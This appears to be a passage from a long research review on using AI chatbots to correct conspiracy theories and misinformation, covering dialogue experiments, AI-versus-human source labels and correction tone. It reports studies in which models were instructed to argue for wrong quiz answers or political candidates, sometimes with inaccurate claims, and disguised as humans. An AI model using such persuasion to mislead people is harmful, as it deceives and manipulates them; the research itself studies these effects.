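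### Conspiracy theories in the first days after an attack

An AI has fewer facts to use against a conspiracy theory when the event is days old and investigators know little. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested AI corrections under these conditions in two experiments. The first took place 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives. The second took place 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, believers talked with an AI that argued against their theory, read a fixed list of the known facts, or talked with an AI about an unrelated topic.

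*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* now reports on 472 believers in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment. (The first version covered only the Trump experiment and gave its size as 789.) Compared with the unrelated chat, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, roughly half the effect for older theories. In each experiment, it also lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts did. The list hardly changed belief, but it didn't backfire.

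People can doubt a conspiracy theory without trusting the authorities. In the Trump experiment, the dialogue didn't increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because little official explanation existed. In the Kirk experiment, trust rose by 5 points compared with the unrelated chat.

The study also tested whether the dialogues made people more skeptical of the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. The first version of the paper reported that people who had been through the dialogue were "half as likely" to believe conspiracy theories about this new event. The current version reports that their *odds* of believing them were about half those of other participants, which is a smaller difference. If 60% of the other participants believed that only a select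 few would ever know the truth, halving the odds would reduce that to about 43%, not 30%.

Even this may be optimistic. The researchers hadn't preregistered the analysis of the Trump experiment. They did preregister the Kirk follow-up, which asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier dialogue had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about that shooting, though it lowered general conspiracy beliefs by about 3 points. The paper now calls the evidence of carry-over "suggestive".

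### Climate and vaccines

The most recent evidence on climate change concerns whether people find an AI credible. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. How credible they found the exchange depended mostly on who they were, with higher ratings from people who already accepted the scientific consensus, younger people and those who knew ChatGPT well. This raises the concern that an AI's corrections may seem least credible to those who most need them. But the study did not measure belief change against a control group, and in the 2024 trial even people with little trust in AI changed their minds.

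Written corrections make people's beliefs about climate more accurate. Nyhan reports in a review that telling people about the scientific consensus makes them more likely to accept that humans are warming the planet.

The failed attempt to reproduce a backfire effect with vaccines is reassuring about corrections in general, but it tested written corrections, not an AI. The closest AI evidence in this report is the Dutch and German trial of chatbots on health conspiracy theories. It suggests that chatbot dialogues can change medical beliefs, but someone who thinks drug companies hide cures may be quite different from a parent worried about side effects. The parent also has to decide whether to vaccinate, and believing a false claim less doesn't guarantee that they will.

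### Do the most committed believers resist?

An average can hide a group that moved the wrong way, so it matters what happened to the people with the strongest beliefs. The AI trials give mixed answers:

- **Antisemitic theories:** The dialogue worked somewhat less well for people who believed most strongly across all six theories, and for those who viewed Jews least favorably. Political party made no significant difference.
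- **Election fraud:** The strongest deniers moved the most.
- **The attack on Trump:** People with strong and weak beliefs moved by similar amounts, and there was no reliable difference between parties.
- **The killing of Kirk:** Stronger believers moved a little more. Someone who started 20 points higher could expect to fall about 3 points further. Party again made no reliable difference.

In these results, belief still fell in the more resistant groups, but by less. However, the most extreme groups were small. The most conspiratorial group in the antisemitism trial had only 104 people, about 35 per condition, which is too few to rule out a modest backfire among them.

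Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "committed". In the election and Kirk trials, it meant being very sure that a claim was true. In the antisemitism trial, it meant believing many related theories or disliking the people they were about. In the 2024 trial, the people who moved least were those who called the theory important to their worldview. Someone can be 95% sure that Oswald had help without caring much about it. The trials are consistent with the idea that certainty alone does little to make people resist a good argument, while attachment makes them somewhat more resistant. However, no trial was designed to separate the two, and people who start near 100 also have more room to lower their ratings.

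### Changing a fact and changing a vote

People often accept a correction without changing a related opinion. After the 2016 fact-checks, Trump's supporters had more accurate beliefs about crime and jobs, but Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in how they felt about Trump. In the eight experiments from 2020, fact-checks shifted feelings toward the people and institutions involved by 0.8 of a point, and shifted beliefs by about 13 times as much.

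Voters who accept a correction but still support the candidate who made the false claim aren't necessarily irrational. A voter who learns that crime has fallen can still prefer a candidate for his views on taxes, or can credit the fall to the tough policing that the candidate supports. One false statement is usually a small part of the case for a politician, so correcting it shouldn't change many votes.

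The AI dialogues mostly follow the same pattern. In Study 1 of the election trial, the tailored dialogue changed beliefs about 2020 but had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties or on whether people expected a fair count in 2024. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue didn't change support for political violence, though support was already so low that it could hardly fall.

Attitudes toward Jews are a partial exception. Overall, the dialogue in the antisemitism trial had no significant effect on how favorably participants viewed Jews. But among the 266 participants who started out unfavorable, it raised ratings by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. Here the false belief may have been a larger part of the reason for the attitude. After a month, a simple comparison of the groups no longer showed a significant difference in attitude, although with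 so few people it could easily have missed one.

AI can shift political preferences when instructed to. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* tested models that argued for particular candidates in four settings, including the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations changed people's voting intentions by more than political advertising typically does, and about a third of the effect lasted for over a month. The models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, as in a debunking dialogue, but they could choose which facts to mention. Some of their claims were inaccurate, more often when they argued for right-leaning candidates, and the less accurate arguments were no more persuasive.

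## Which parts of a corrective dialogue change minds

In a debunking dialogue, the AI supplies facts, but it is also friendly, writes at length, answers objections and seems to have no stake in the matter. Any of these could change a person's mind. Comparing the dialogue with a chat about cats and dogs shows that the dialogue as a whole works, but not which parts matter.

A component experiment tests which features of a dialogue change minds by giving one group the full dialogue and each of the other groups a version with one feature removed or changed. For example, if the full dialogue lowers belief by 11 points and a version without the friendliness also lowers it by 11, the friendliness wasn't necessary for the effect. If that version lowers belief by only 4 points, most of the effect depended on the friendliness.

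This method can miss the effect of features that substitute for each other. For example, friendliness and apparent neutrality might each be enough to keep people listening. In that case, removing only one would make no difference, even though removing both might ruin the dialogue.

### Eight versions of one dialogue

In Study 1 of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,290 Americans who believed in conspiracy theories to one of eight versions of a dialogue with GPT-4. The baseline version closely followed the 2024 trial.

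| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | Told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Overt | Told participants the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
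| Adversarial | Told participants they would be debating the AI | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Abstracted Summary | Left the participant's evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Belief-First Rating | Asked for the first rating before participants described their evidence in detail | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| No Facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

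The Abstracted Summary and Belief-First Rating versions test how belief is measured rather than the dialogue itself. In the baseline, the statement that participants rate often includes their own evidence, so someone could lower their rating because one detail turned out to be wrong while still believing the theory. Writing out the evidence might also affect the first rating. Neither problem seems to explain the result, since belief fell about as much in both versions as in the baseline.

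Belief fell slightly less in the Overt version than in the baseline, but the difference could easily be chance. This is surprising if reactance is a serious problem, because announcing an attempt to persuade someone should make them resist. However, the Overt and Adversarial versions were gentle tests, because participants in both still read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The AI's instructions also stayed the same, so it remained polite. None of the versions varied how bluntly the AI worded its correction, which other experiments have studied.

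No version was designed to remove friendliness, but two mostly did. When the researchers told the AI to inform people or to be brief, it kept its evidence and cut the pleasantries, with no detectable loss of effect. The Concise version was still fairly long, with the AI writing an average of 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 in the baseline.

The groups were too small for any one comparison to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the baseline effect. A feature that added 2 or 3 points could therefore have gone unnoticed. Costello and colleagues estimate at least a 97% chance that each of the six successful variants kept half or more of the baseline effect.

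### The version that failed

In the No Facts version, the AI had to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but it couldn't use counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason. It mostly used stories, metaphors and sympathy. For example, it asked a participant who believed the US government had orchestrated the 9/11 attacks to imagine the heartache of the victims' families, but the participant's rating stayed at 60.

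In the dialogue without evidence, 5.7% of participants who started above the midpoint ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the baseline. Costello and colleagues called the effect of this arm "null" in an earlier version of the paper, with 1,297 participants, but the current version reports a small fall in belief. Some of that fall is probably drift, which can't be measured in Study 1 because it had no control group that talked about something else. If belief drifted by 1.4 points, as it did in the control group of Study 2, the dialogue without evidence accounts for only 2 or 3 points.

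So most of the effect depends on evidence and argument. Friendliness can't replace them, since the AI was about as friendly in this version as in the baseline. Costello and colleagues point to similar results in politics. AI canvassers in Canadian and Polish elections became much less persuasive when researchers stopped them from making factual claims, and on British political issues the most effective strategy was having the AI use many facts.

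However, the No Facts instructions removed more than facts, including sources, logic and direct answers to what the participant had said. Of the participants in this version who explained their reaction, 24% complained that the AI was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% in the other versions. This version may therefore have failed partly because the AI ignored people's points, which is annoying with or without facts.

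The AI also didn't follow the instructions perfectly. It gave one believer in an ancient secret society a reason to doubt, saying how hard it would be for a global group to keep a secret for centuries. That participant's rating fell from 75 to 50. Lapses like this would make a dialogue without evidence look more effective than it is.

The experiment shows that people respond to what an AI presents as evidence, but not that they can tell good evidence from bad. Participants had little chance to check the AI's claims, and AI dialogues can also strengthen conspiracy beliefs. There is slight evidence that the truth matters. Among the 906 participants' theories that another AI model judged false or mostly false, belief fell by an average of 13.4 points in the baseline and 2.9 in No Facts, a wider gap than in the full sample. This would make sense if evidence is what changes minds, because an AI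 has more of it to use against a false theory than against one that is partly true.

### Facts, logic and values

Adding more facts doesn't seem to help. The Concise version contained a third fewer factual claims than the baseline and did at least as well. Across 1,963 conversations from both studies, the share of the AI's claims that were specific facts had no clear relation to how far belief fell. However, belief fell by an extra 1.5 points for every 10 percentage points more of the claims that were logical inferences, although this link was weaker when the researchers counted the inferences instead of using their share. A typical inference was that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for more than 50 years.

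A separate analysis rated the AI's first messages in Study 1 on 16 persuasion strategies. Rebutting the participant's specific claims and citing sources were associated with larger drops in belief. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy were not. The most likely explanation is that people need a good answer to their own reasons for believing, and that a few relevant facts can provide one.

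An AI might also help people find such an answer by asking questions. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and they held it less firmly afterward. This is consistent with the No Facts result, because asking someone to examine their reasons is also an appeal to reason.

An AI could also tailor its argument to a person's values instead of their evidence. For example, it could tell a Republican who doubts the 2020 election result that accepting the count is part of respecting the Constitution, without discussing ballots. None of the eight versions tested this kind of tailoring, so the nearest evidence comes from differences in what the AI happened to say. When the share of its claims that were moral or political was 10 percentage points higher, belief fell by 2 points less.

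That doesn't prove that talking about values fails, let alone backfires, because the AI made more moral and political claims when a theory was vague or plausible, and such theories are harder to refute. A fair test would randomly assign people to one kind of argument or the other.

A correction doesn't always need an appeal to values, though one might help. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity*, factual information raised Republicans' trust in elections.

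### One message or a conversation

An assistant correcting a mistake usually gets one reply rather than three rounds of debate. Study 2 of *Just the Facts* tested whether one reply is enough, using the newer GPT-5.2 and 903 participants. One group had the full dialogue, another read a single message in which the AI answered the reasons they had given, and a control group talked about something else.

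Belief fell by 11.8 points after the single message, compared with 14.6 after the dialogue. Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 100%. About 5% of the dialogue group quit before the final rating, compared with fewer than 1% of those who got the message. If everyone who quit had kept their original belief, the dialogue's advantage would shrink from 2.9 points to 2.2.

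The single message also did much better than the fixed list of facts in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. The AI tailored each single message to its reader, while everyone read the same list, so tailoring may matter more than back-and-forth. But the list concerned events only days old, so less evidence was available for it. A better test would compare tailored and untailored messages of the same length about the same theory.

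*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared a conversation with an article that contained much the same material. The experiment, known as ElectionBot, involved 5,432 registered voters just before the 2024 US presidential election. GPT-4o wrote articles rebutting rumors about noncitizens voting or about errors in the voter rolls, such as dead people who were still registered. Some participants read the articles, while others talked with a scripted chatbot that presented the articles' arguments, asked for a reaction and answered questions. A placebo group got an article or a chat on a neutral topic, such as plans for voting.

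All the participants then read real news articles that spread the rumors. This order makes the experiment a test of prebunking, which means rebutting a false claim before people encounter it. But the rebuttals contradicted what many participants already believed. Republicans rated their agreement with the rumors at about 7 out of 10 before the experiment began.

Across both formats combined, the rebuttals lowered agreement with the rumors by 0.32 points on the 10-point scale compared with the placebo. When 4,385 of the participants answered again after the election, the difference was 0.20 points. Confidence in the national election rose by 0.16 points at first, but the later difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment took place during a fierce campaign, and many participants barely engaged with the material. The effects were larger among those who did engage with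 it.

Linegar and colleagues conclude that the articles reduced belief in rumors about as much as the chatbot did, while the chatbot may have done more to increase trust in the election. The evidence that the two formats reduced belief equally is weak. About 90% of participants were assigned to the chatbot format, which left only 624 in the article format, including those who read a placebo. By a rough calculation from the combined results, the margin of error for the articles alone would be about as large as the effect itself. The experiment can rule out a very large advantage for conversation, but an article half as effective as the chatbot could have produced similar results.

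### What participants wrote back

The transcripts can show whether someone whose rating didn't change was indifferent to the AI's arguments or furious at them, which an average can't. For *'Stupid robot' or 'enlightening, smart technology'?* (2026), Brown, Wardle and Scales reread the conversations from the 2024 trial, combining statistical models with a close reading for recurring themes to study how participants evaluated the AI, engaged with it and resisted it. They found that resistance was central among those most invested in their theory.

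*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes several ways participants resisted the AI. Some treated it as a naive person who believed whatever it read. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Some distrusted the official sources behind its evidence, and others argued that liberals program all chatbots. A few refused to argue with a machine at all, including one who was sick of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

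Wardle and colleagues draw three objections from this material:

- **People don't all receive the same message.** One person may see the AI as an expert and another may see it as a corporate mouthpiece. Researchers could therefore credit the arguments with an effect that depends on how people see the AI.
- **Nobody controls what the AI does.** A one-paragraph prompt produced 1.4 million words of conversation. The AI often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counseling method in which the counselor asks open questions, affirms the person and reflects back what they say. Its instructions didn't mention these techniques.
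- **Resisters may be worse off.** Their belief may have hardened, or they may have left with a lasting distrust of chatbots.

*Just the Facts* doesn't discuss this analysis, but its results answer much of the second objection. A dry dialogue full of evidence worked well and a warm one without evidence did badly, the reverse of what we would expect if counseling techniques were producing the effect.

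The first objection is partly right, because people's views of AI do affect how well evidence works. Combining the 2024 trial with Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues estimate that each extra step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI added about 2 points to the dialogue's effect. But those views can't explain why No Facts did so much worse, since random assignment should have spread them evenly across the eight versions. Evidence still seems to be necessary for a large effect.

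They also tested Kerem Oktar's suggestion in Nautilus that beliefs tying people to their community are hard to shift. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared their theory, the dialogue still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group. This effect was smaller than average, but the overall trend could have been due to chance. The test also can't show what happens when such a person talks to those friends afterwards.

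The third objection remains open. The component experiments measured belief right after the conversation and didn't ask whether people trusted AI less afterward. The transcripts can't settle it either, because angry quotations don't show how common anger was or whether belief would have hardened without the dialogue. Brown and colleagues also did their analysis before the September 2026 correction of the trial's data, so any figures linking the conversations to survey answers may need rechecking.

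People's written explanations are more useful for finding out how a correction failed. In Study 1 of *Just the Facts*, 474 people whose belief hadn't fallen explained why the AI didn't persuade them. Some said it had agreed with them when it had argued against their theory, so they needed a clearer correction rather than a more persuasive one. Others wanted sources, which an assistant could easily provide. Those who didn't trust AI at all may need to hear the same facts from someone else.

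Complaints are an imperfect guide to belief, though, and a user who complains about a correction may have accepted part of it. Among participants whose belief fell, 15% still criticized the AI, and 11% of those whose belief didn't fall said something positive about it.

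## Corrections from an AI and from a person compared

Suppose a colleague and an AI assistant each tell the user with two shops that the overall rate is 25%, not 20%. If they use the same words, any difference in the user's reaction comes from who the user thinks is speaking. If their explanations differ, the user may also react differently because one explanation is better.

Researchers isolate the effect of the speaker by showing everyone the same message but telling some people that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. They compare the writing by having people and models argue for the same conclusion. The success of the debunking dialogues doesn't show how the AI label affected people or how the AI's writing compares with a person's, because the AI may have succeeded despite its label.

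### One AI under two labels

Boissin and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for two rounds with 955 people about one of their beliefs. The belief was a conspiracy theory for 506 of them and another claim that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience, for the other 449. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the AI wrote in a human-like style.

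Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other claims. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. (The PsyPost article by Dolan (2025), *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, gives the falls as about 12 and 6 percentage points, but those are percentages of the starting belief.)

This result depends on participants taking the label "expert" to mean a human, which it doesn't strictly mean. In their closing comments, 45% of the expert group described their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and 34% wrote too little to tell. If only half the group thought they were talking to a person, any effect of that belief would appear about half as large as it really is. The result still held when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

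Boissin and colleagues also calculated that their data favored a model without label or style effects over one with them by more than 500,000 to 1. This ratio is less decisive than it sounds, because the overall effect of the label was only one of six extra terms in the rejected model.

Ballot and colleagues did more to make the human label believable. They told participants they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They also slowed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the experiment only during office hours. In fact, Claude Sonnet 4.0 wrote the arguments under both labels, and a second copy of the model reworded them to sound human. The participants were 554 American and British adults with negative attitudes toward the COVID-19 vaccine, and the conversations were about COVID-19 conspiracy theories.

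The dialogue lowered belief by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 points with the human label, compared with a chat about the fire department. Ballot and colleagues had predicted a larger drop with the AI label.

The gap may be smaller than the reported 5.9 points. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those who got the human label. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade, and the researchers didn't remove similar people from the AI group. By a rough calculation, including those 87 people would shrink the gap to about 1.4 points if they hadn't changed their beliefs at all, or to about 4 points if they had moved as much as the AI group did.

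In a third experiment, *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a false or unsupported belief. They thought their partner was ChatGPT, an expert on the topic or another survey participant who disagreed with them. Certainty fell under all three labels. The expert label was more effective than the fellow-participant label, but the ChatGPT label was no more effective than the fellow-participant label. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), one of the researchers concludes that the content probably matters more than the speaker, though people still preferred a human expert.

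The AI label gave no detectable advantage in any of these experiments, but the results conflict on whether it was a disadvantage. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, where they have more at stake personally, and that attitudes toward chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment. A simpler explanation is that their human label was clearer.

Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to matter little when they read only one message and have no firm views on its subject. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, but participants were told that the author was an expert AI, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing at all. Support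 rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose by 1.0 point less under the AI label than under the human one, with a margin of error from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label. Few people had strong opinions on these policies, so the study is weak evidence about corrections, which contradict something the reader already believes.

People may also rate an AI's text as less accurate and still be persuaded by it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that an AI label lowered a text's perceived accuracy and people's interest in the policy it described, but had no significant effect on their support for that policy. Gallegos and colleagues found no significant drop in perceived accuracy, so the effect on accuracy ratings is not consistent across studies.

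### Bots and people correcting strangers online

Many people who read a correction on social media didn't make the mistake themselves. *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025) studied such readers with a mock Reddit thread. The 1,576 participants were American parents whose children weren't fully vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. In the thread, someone claimed that HPV vaccines raise the risk of autoimmune diseases. The same correction came from either an account called "AI_checker" or an ordinary user.

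On a five-point scale of how accurate their beliefs were, parents averaged 3.53 after the bot's correction and 3.34 after the user's. A control group that saw no thread averaged 3.26. Only the bot's group was significantly more accurate than the control group, but this doesn't show that bots correct better than people, because the difference between the bot's and user's groups wasn't significant when Tang and colleagues compared them directly. The control group also hadn't read the false claim, so each correction had to undo any harm the claim had done before it could raise accuracy above the control group's.

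In some versions, another user replied that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. Parents' beliefs about this second claim showed no detectable difference whether a person corrected it, the bot answered it, the bot repeated its earlier correction, or nobody replied. Only 46% to 60% of parents could correctly say who had made the first correction.

Experiments on political posts have produced conflicting results on who responds to an AI label. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the US and Britain. AI fact-checks lowered belief in false news more than human fact-checks did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source.

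Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, recruited 1,450 Republicans to use a simulated social media feed, where fictional posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false. AI labels reduced reactions, comments and reposts on the false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. The effects were small, though. Across all label types, engagement with misleading posts fell by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%.

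Some of the conflict may arise because engaging with a correction is different from believing it. The results also depend on which human the AI is compared with. Republican politicians have spent years accusing professional fact-checkers of bias, so Republicans may view an AI favorably next to a fact-checker but less favorably next to a friendly trainee social worker.

*Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 480 people rated fact-checks lower in quality when the source was an AI than when it was a person. They gave higher ratings to fact-checks from a person and an AI working together.

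### Why an AI might be easier to hear

Psychologists had good reasons to expect that people would accept a correction more readily if it was labelled as coming from an AI. People might find it less embarrassing to admit a mistake to a machine, feel less pressured by it, or assume that it has no motive to mislead them. They might also assume that machines are objective and precise, a mental shortcut called the machine heuristic.

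Ballot and colleagues tested these ideas by asking participants about the conversation afterward. The answers gave little support to the embarrassment explanation. People who thought they were talking to an AI reported slightly more threat to their self-image, agreeing more with statements such as "The responses I received undermined my sense of self-worth". So people apparently can lose face in front of software. Face threat was also not significantly linked to belief change once the researchers accounted for the other explanations.

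This test doesn't rule out every form of the embarrassment explanation. The supposed human was an anonymous stranger online, and most people feel little embarrassment at being wrong in front of a stranger they can't identify. An AI may still spare someone the embarrassment of being wrong in front of a boss or a doctor, but that is a conjecture.

The AI label also made people feel that their freedom was slightly more threatened, but it didn't significantly change how much counterarguing they reported. Reactance therefore doesn't explain why corrections from an AI would be easier to accept, and it didn't reliably explain the human label's advantage either.

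Perceived neutrality helped explain that advantage. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the supposed AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. Statistically, perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 points of the 5.9-point difference between the labels. But participants rated neutrality after the conversation, so some may have seen their partner as more neutral because they had already changed their minds.

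An experiment can avoid this problem by changing people's view of the AI's neutrality before they talk to it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the party they opposed. The strongest version added a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

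Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, an explicit accusation of bias, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The warned participants wrote more and argued more. Every participant had a debunking conversation, so some of the 1.20-point fall may be regression to the mean. If so, the warning removed more than 28% of the real effect, though most of it still remained.

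Perceived neutrality therefore does seem to make people more open to a correction, but an AI doesn't get it automatically.

The evidence on the machine heuristic is weaker. In Ballot and colleagues' AI group, people who thought more highly of machines changed their minds more, but the researchers again asked about these opinions afterward. In *Artificial Influence?*, seeing AI as objective and knowledgeable didn't significantly alter the effect of the ChatGPT label. The heuristic can also lower trust in a machine. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, found that trust in a fact-checker depended partly on the idea that algorithms are more precise than people and partly on the idea that they lack human judgment. They measured trust, and their findings may not carry over to belief.

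### Expertise, a human manner and distrust

Designers can also give a chatbot credentials or a human manner without hiding that it is an AI. Ho, Wijaya and Ou (2025) varied both in *Designing chatbots for misinformation correction*. Human-like cues made people trust the chatbot more and more willing to share its corrections. Presenting the chatbot as an expert strengthened the effect of those cues on how credible the corrections seemed. But Boissin and colleagues found that a human-like style made no difference to belief, so such cues may improve people's impression of a chatbot without making its corrections more effective.

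*AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) compared corrections that gave evidence with those that appealed to authority, and found that appeals to authority were associated with lower credibility for the AI. For the user with two shops, "100 out of 400" is therefore likely to be a better argument than "as an expert in statistics".

In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) showed people a false claim that falling gun ownership had cut violent crime in Kentucky, followed by an automated correction. When the researchers described the fact-checker as 67% accurate, people who favored gun control were more likely to keep believing the claim. This pattern was weaker when the stated accuracy was 97%.

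Some of what Amaddio and colleagues call a bias may be reasonable, because it makes sense to lean on prior beliefs when the corrector is often wrong. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a claim and a fact-checker calls it false. If the fact-checker is right 67% of the time about true and false claims alike, the person should still be about 66% sure. If it is right 97% of the time, the person should drop to about 11%.

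General distrust of AI was only a modest obstacle in the conspiracy trials. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people's initial trust in AI didn't detectably change the effect of the bias warning.

People can also distrust one company's AI rather than AI in general. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied how people on X use two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, to check facts. When people knew which model had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. Knowing only that a correction came from an AI may soon be of little use in predicting how people will respond to it.

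### Who argues better

In the label experiments, an AI wrote everything, whereas *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared human persuaders with a model. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned extra money for persuading them. The participants knew their partner might be a human or an AI. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

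People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human persuader and 82.4% with Claude. Of every 30 answers people would have got wrong alone, the human fixed about 8 and Claude about 12. Claude was also better at misleading people. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude.

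The advantage isn't universal. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was no better than the human persuaders at steering people to the right answer, though it was better at steering them to the wrong one. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared people and a model in live Hebrew conversations about controversial topics. According to Liu and colleagues, the model was about as persuasive as the people, even when participants knew they were talking to an AI. Corrections are also easier to accept in a quiz, since few people are attached to their answers to trivia questions.

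Some evidence also comes from real corrections on X, where volunteers write Community Notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports that 18% of human notes earned "helpful" status, a higher share than for notes by language models. But only 1.1% of the models' notes received "not helpful" status, compared with 4.1% of the human ones. The study's own AI writer earned "helpful" status for 13% of its notes, which put it ahead of 85% of individual human writers. The AI notes went up later and so collected fewer ratings, which lowers their scores. These ratings don't show which notes changed readers' minds.

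People usually explain an AI's success by saying that it has more evidence, finds it faster and stays patient. Claude also wrote more in the quiz, averaging 70 words per question, while the humans, who had money at stake, averaged 14. But length was only weakly linked to persuasion there, and in the component experiments a concise AI changed minds as effectively as a wordy one. Content may matter more than length. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) cites earlier work in which models appealed to logic more often than people did, while people relied more on expressions of support and trust.

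Quick replies don't seem to be essential, since Ballot and colleagues' human-label group changed their minds more despite artificial delays in the replies. The ability to research quickly may be essential, though. Esther Boissin told Dolan that a person with the same knowledge could probably do as well as the AI, but that assembling so much information during a conversation is extremely difficult. Her explanation is plausible but untested, as is the idea that patience helps. A fair test would give human experts time to prepare and then have them and an AI argue against the same false beliefs under the same label.

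Liu and colleagues also found that Claude sounded more certain than the human persuaders, using more words such as "completely" and "totally". This was the only feature of its language that still helped to explain its advantage when the researchers considered several features together. The finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly vary the wording. Sounding certain also has a drawback when the speaker is wrong. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point per question, mostly because people stopped following it when it argued for wrong answers. After participants stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, the share of its later suggestions that they followed fell from 73% to 61%. After the same experience with a human persuader, that share hardly changed.

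## Blunt, softened and hedged corrections compared

Claude's confident wording may have helped it persuade people in the quiz experiment, but testing this requires changing the wording while keeping the facts the same. The simplest experiments of this kind used corrections from people on social media, and others used chatbots.

### Rude and kind replies to a false post

Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed in which someone had posted a meme claiming that pasteurizing milk kills its nutrients. One group saw the post with no replies. The other groups saw two users reply that pasteurization doesn't affect the nutrients, with links to US health agencies. The neutral replies gave only the facts. The affirming replies added sympathy ("I know it can be super confusing, but this isn't true"). The uncivil replies told the poster not to be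 "stupid" and mentioned "idiots like you".

People who saw no correction averaged 4.22 on a seven-point scale measuring belief that raw milk is more nutritious. The average was 3.11 after neutral replies, 3.15 after uncivil ones and 3.31 after affirming ones, and the three tones didn't differ significantly. The replies also mentioned that pasteurization keeps people from getting sick. This lowered belief that raw milk is safe from 3.02 to between 2.74 and 2.78, again with no significant difference between tones.

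Participants did notice the rudeness, rating the uncivil replies 4.08 out of 7 for incivility and the neutral ones 2.81. They even rated the original post as ruder when the replies to it were rude, although its wording never changed.

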